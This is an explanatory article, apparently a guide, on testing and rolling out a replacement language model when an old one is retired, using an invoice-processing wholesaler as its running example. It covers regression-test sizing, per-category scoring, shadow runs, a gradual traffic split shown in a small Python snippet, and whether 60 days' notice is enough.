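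The figure of 210 is too low if the versions differ a lot. When Xu and Wu compared one reply from each model on 300 instruction-following prompts, 47 went from right to wrong between GPT-5.5 and Sol, and 25 went from wrong to right. With that many changes, detecting a 5-point fall would take about 750 prompts.

Comparing one reply from each model is also an unreliable way to identify which inputs have regressed. Across all of Xu and Wu's comparisons, this method found 175 new failures, but only 87 were on items that had reliably regressed, and it missed more than half of the 202 reliable regressions. Before rewriting a prompt to fix a newly failing invoice, the developer should run that invoice several more times on both versions.

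The test invoices should also come from many suppliers. Fifty invoices from one supplier share a layout, so a model that misreads one will probably misread most of them, and the set provides much less information than fifty invoices with different layouts. Kotawala saw this effect on a knowledge test. The test could not reliably resolve four of the nine gaps between neighboring models, and that number rose to six when the analysis allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject.

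### Why one total score isn't enough

The results below are invented, but a wholesaler could easily get something like them from 430 test invoices.

| Type of document | Number | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices | 330 | 314 (95%) | 327 (99%) |
| Foreign-currency invoices | 60 | 57 (95%) | 57 (95%) |
| Credit notes | 40 | 38 (95%) | 28 (70%) |
| Total | 430 | 409 (95.1%) | 412 (95.8%) |

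The new version gets 30% of credit notes wrong, but an approval rule based on the total would still allow the switch, because the total has gone up. A credit note records money that the supplier owes the wholesaler, so a program that mistakes one for an invoice pays out money it should have deducted.

A drop from 95% to 70% shows up clearly in 40 documents, but a drop to 90% would not. To detect the smaller drop in credit notes alone, the wholesaler would need a couple of hundred of them, so the test set should contain many more of the rare, expensive documents than ordinary traffic does. Checking more categories also makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent categories tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The simplest remedy is to use a stricter level for each category, which requires still more documents.

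How the deployer defines a correct reply can matter as much as the categories. On the instruction-following test, Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower when the scorer ignored small differences in formatting. Software that needs an exact format would fail more often with Sol, so the wholesaler should score each reply by passing it through the real accounting import.

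No finite test can prove 100% compliance with a format either. If 300 replies in a row are valid, the wholesaler can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At 100 invoices a day, that could still mean about one failure a day.

### From the test set to live payments

The first step is to find every program that calls the old model. Microsoft recommends an inventory that lists each application's model version, API version, upgrade policy, fallback, retirement stage and owner.

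The wholesaler can build its test set from past invoices whose payments it has since confirmed, so the correct answers are already known. It should keep the set in its own files, because a provider's testing service may close. OpenAI scheduled its testing service, Evals, to close on November 30, 2026, and sends customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, a paper by staff at the software company Verint, describes how the company had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers 5.3 million questions a month. Verint began with eleven models that had passed its vetting and ran the checks that took the least effort first. It rejected two models because they couldn't reliably produce the required XML, which it could test without human judgment. It rejected others because they did worse than the old model on correctness or speed. Verint chose two replacements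 because no single model covered every region and also handled files.

Verint also had to grade free-text answers. On the company's own questions, the best automatic grader accepted more than a third of the answers that humans had judged wrong. The invoice program avoids this problem because software can compare a date or a total exactly.

After the test set, both versions should read every live invoice for a week or two, with only the old version's output going to the accounting system. At the GPT-6.1 Terra prices given earlier, a second reading of 100 invoices a day adds about 12 cents to the daily bill. Running both versions shows how well the new one handles current invoices and how its speed and token use differ. In Xu and Wu's instruction-following test, Sol used 36% more tokens per request than GPT-5.5.

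The new version can then handle a small share of real payments. One way to divide them is by invoice number, so that a retry always goes to the same model:

```python
import zlib

share = 5  # percent of invoices sent to the new version
bucket = zlib.crc32(invoice_number.encode()) % 100
model = NEW_MODEL if bucket < share else OLD_MODEL
```

At 5% of traffic, the new version would handle about 70 invoices in two weeks, far too few to detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%. This stage is for finding practical faults, such as a timeout, a usage limit or a field that the accounting system rejects. A large company with a million requests a day could also use it to measure accuracy.

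Setting `share` back to 0 returns everything to the old version, but only until the retirement date, so a team that finishes its migration on the last day cannot roll back. The wholesaler should aim to have the new version handling all payments at least a month before that date, so that one month-end reconciliation takes place while the old version still runs.

A developer in *Prompt Regression Testing*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, suggests also trying a prompt on a weaker model. A prompt that only just works on the current model could break after even a small change.

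### Is 60 days enough?

Kim estimates that 82% of moves away from retired models in the open-source projects studied came after the shutdown date. The table groups the larger retirements by how much notice developers had.

| Notice | What was retired | Moves made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 76 days | Five sets of Claude models | 79% to 97% |
| 114 days | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98% |
| About 6 months | Four sets of OpenAI models | 59% to 97% |
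| 234 days | GPT-4o realtime preview | 71% |
| 1 year | OpenAI's Assistants API | 14% |

Kim concludes that longer notice is the policy most clearly linked to moving on time. That may be right, but the pattern depends heavily on the last row. The Assistants API was a whole way of building applications, so replacing it meant rewriting code, which may have forced people to plan. Even with six months' notice, most projects moved late. A late move doesn't always mean that a program broke. Among the late moves that Kim's coders confirmed as genuine, 40% were repairs to something in use, and 45% looked planned and mentioned no failure.

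Few of these projects seem to have tested the replacement. Only 4.5% of the messages attached to the code changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, though some developers may have tested without saying so.

A migration can fit into 60 days if the tests already exist. Tursio, the company in *Prompt Migration*, needed about 60 days for its first migration but only a couple of weeks for later ones, helped by a set of 110 test questions drawn from customers' real workloads. Its old prompts had still passed 98% of the company's tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5 preview, so even a small share of failures can take a lot of work to fix. Verint's old prompt still worked well on the new models, and three ways of adapting it to one of them did not clearly improve the results.

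A small team with a test set could reasonably spend two weeks on testing and repairs, two weeks running both versions, and a month with the new version live and the old one in reserve. A team that first has to collect invoices and write rules could use up most of the 60 days before it has anything to compare.

Replacing a model is harder in a regulated product, because developers can't speed up other people's approvals. Sixty days' notice gives them about 43 working days, minus any holidays. Even at Verint, which is not a typical regulated case, a model had to pass checks on bias, privacy, licensing and data storage location before anyone tested its answers. If a medical or financial product needs a formal review of each new model, 60 days will often be too short when the review starts with the retirement notice.

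Such a team should start when a plausible successor comes out, and treat the earliest retirement date that Anthropic publishes as its deadline. Starting then would have doubled the time available for replacing Claude Opus 4.5, because the recommended replacement, Claude Opus 5.5, came out four months before the planned retirement date. It would have helped much less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose recommended replacement came out only two days before Anthropic gave notice. A team that needed more time could have approved Claude Sonnet 5, which had been available since June, or moved to a host that kept the old model longer.
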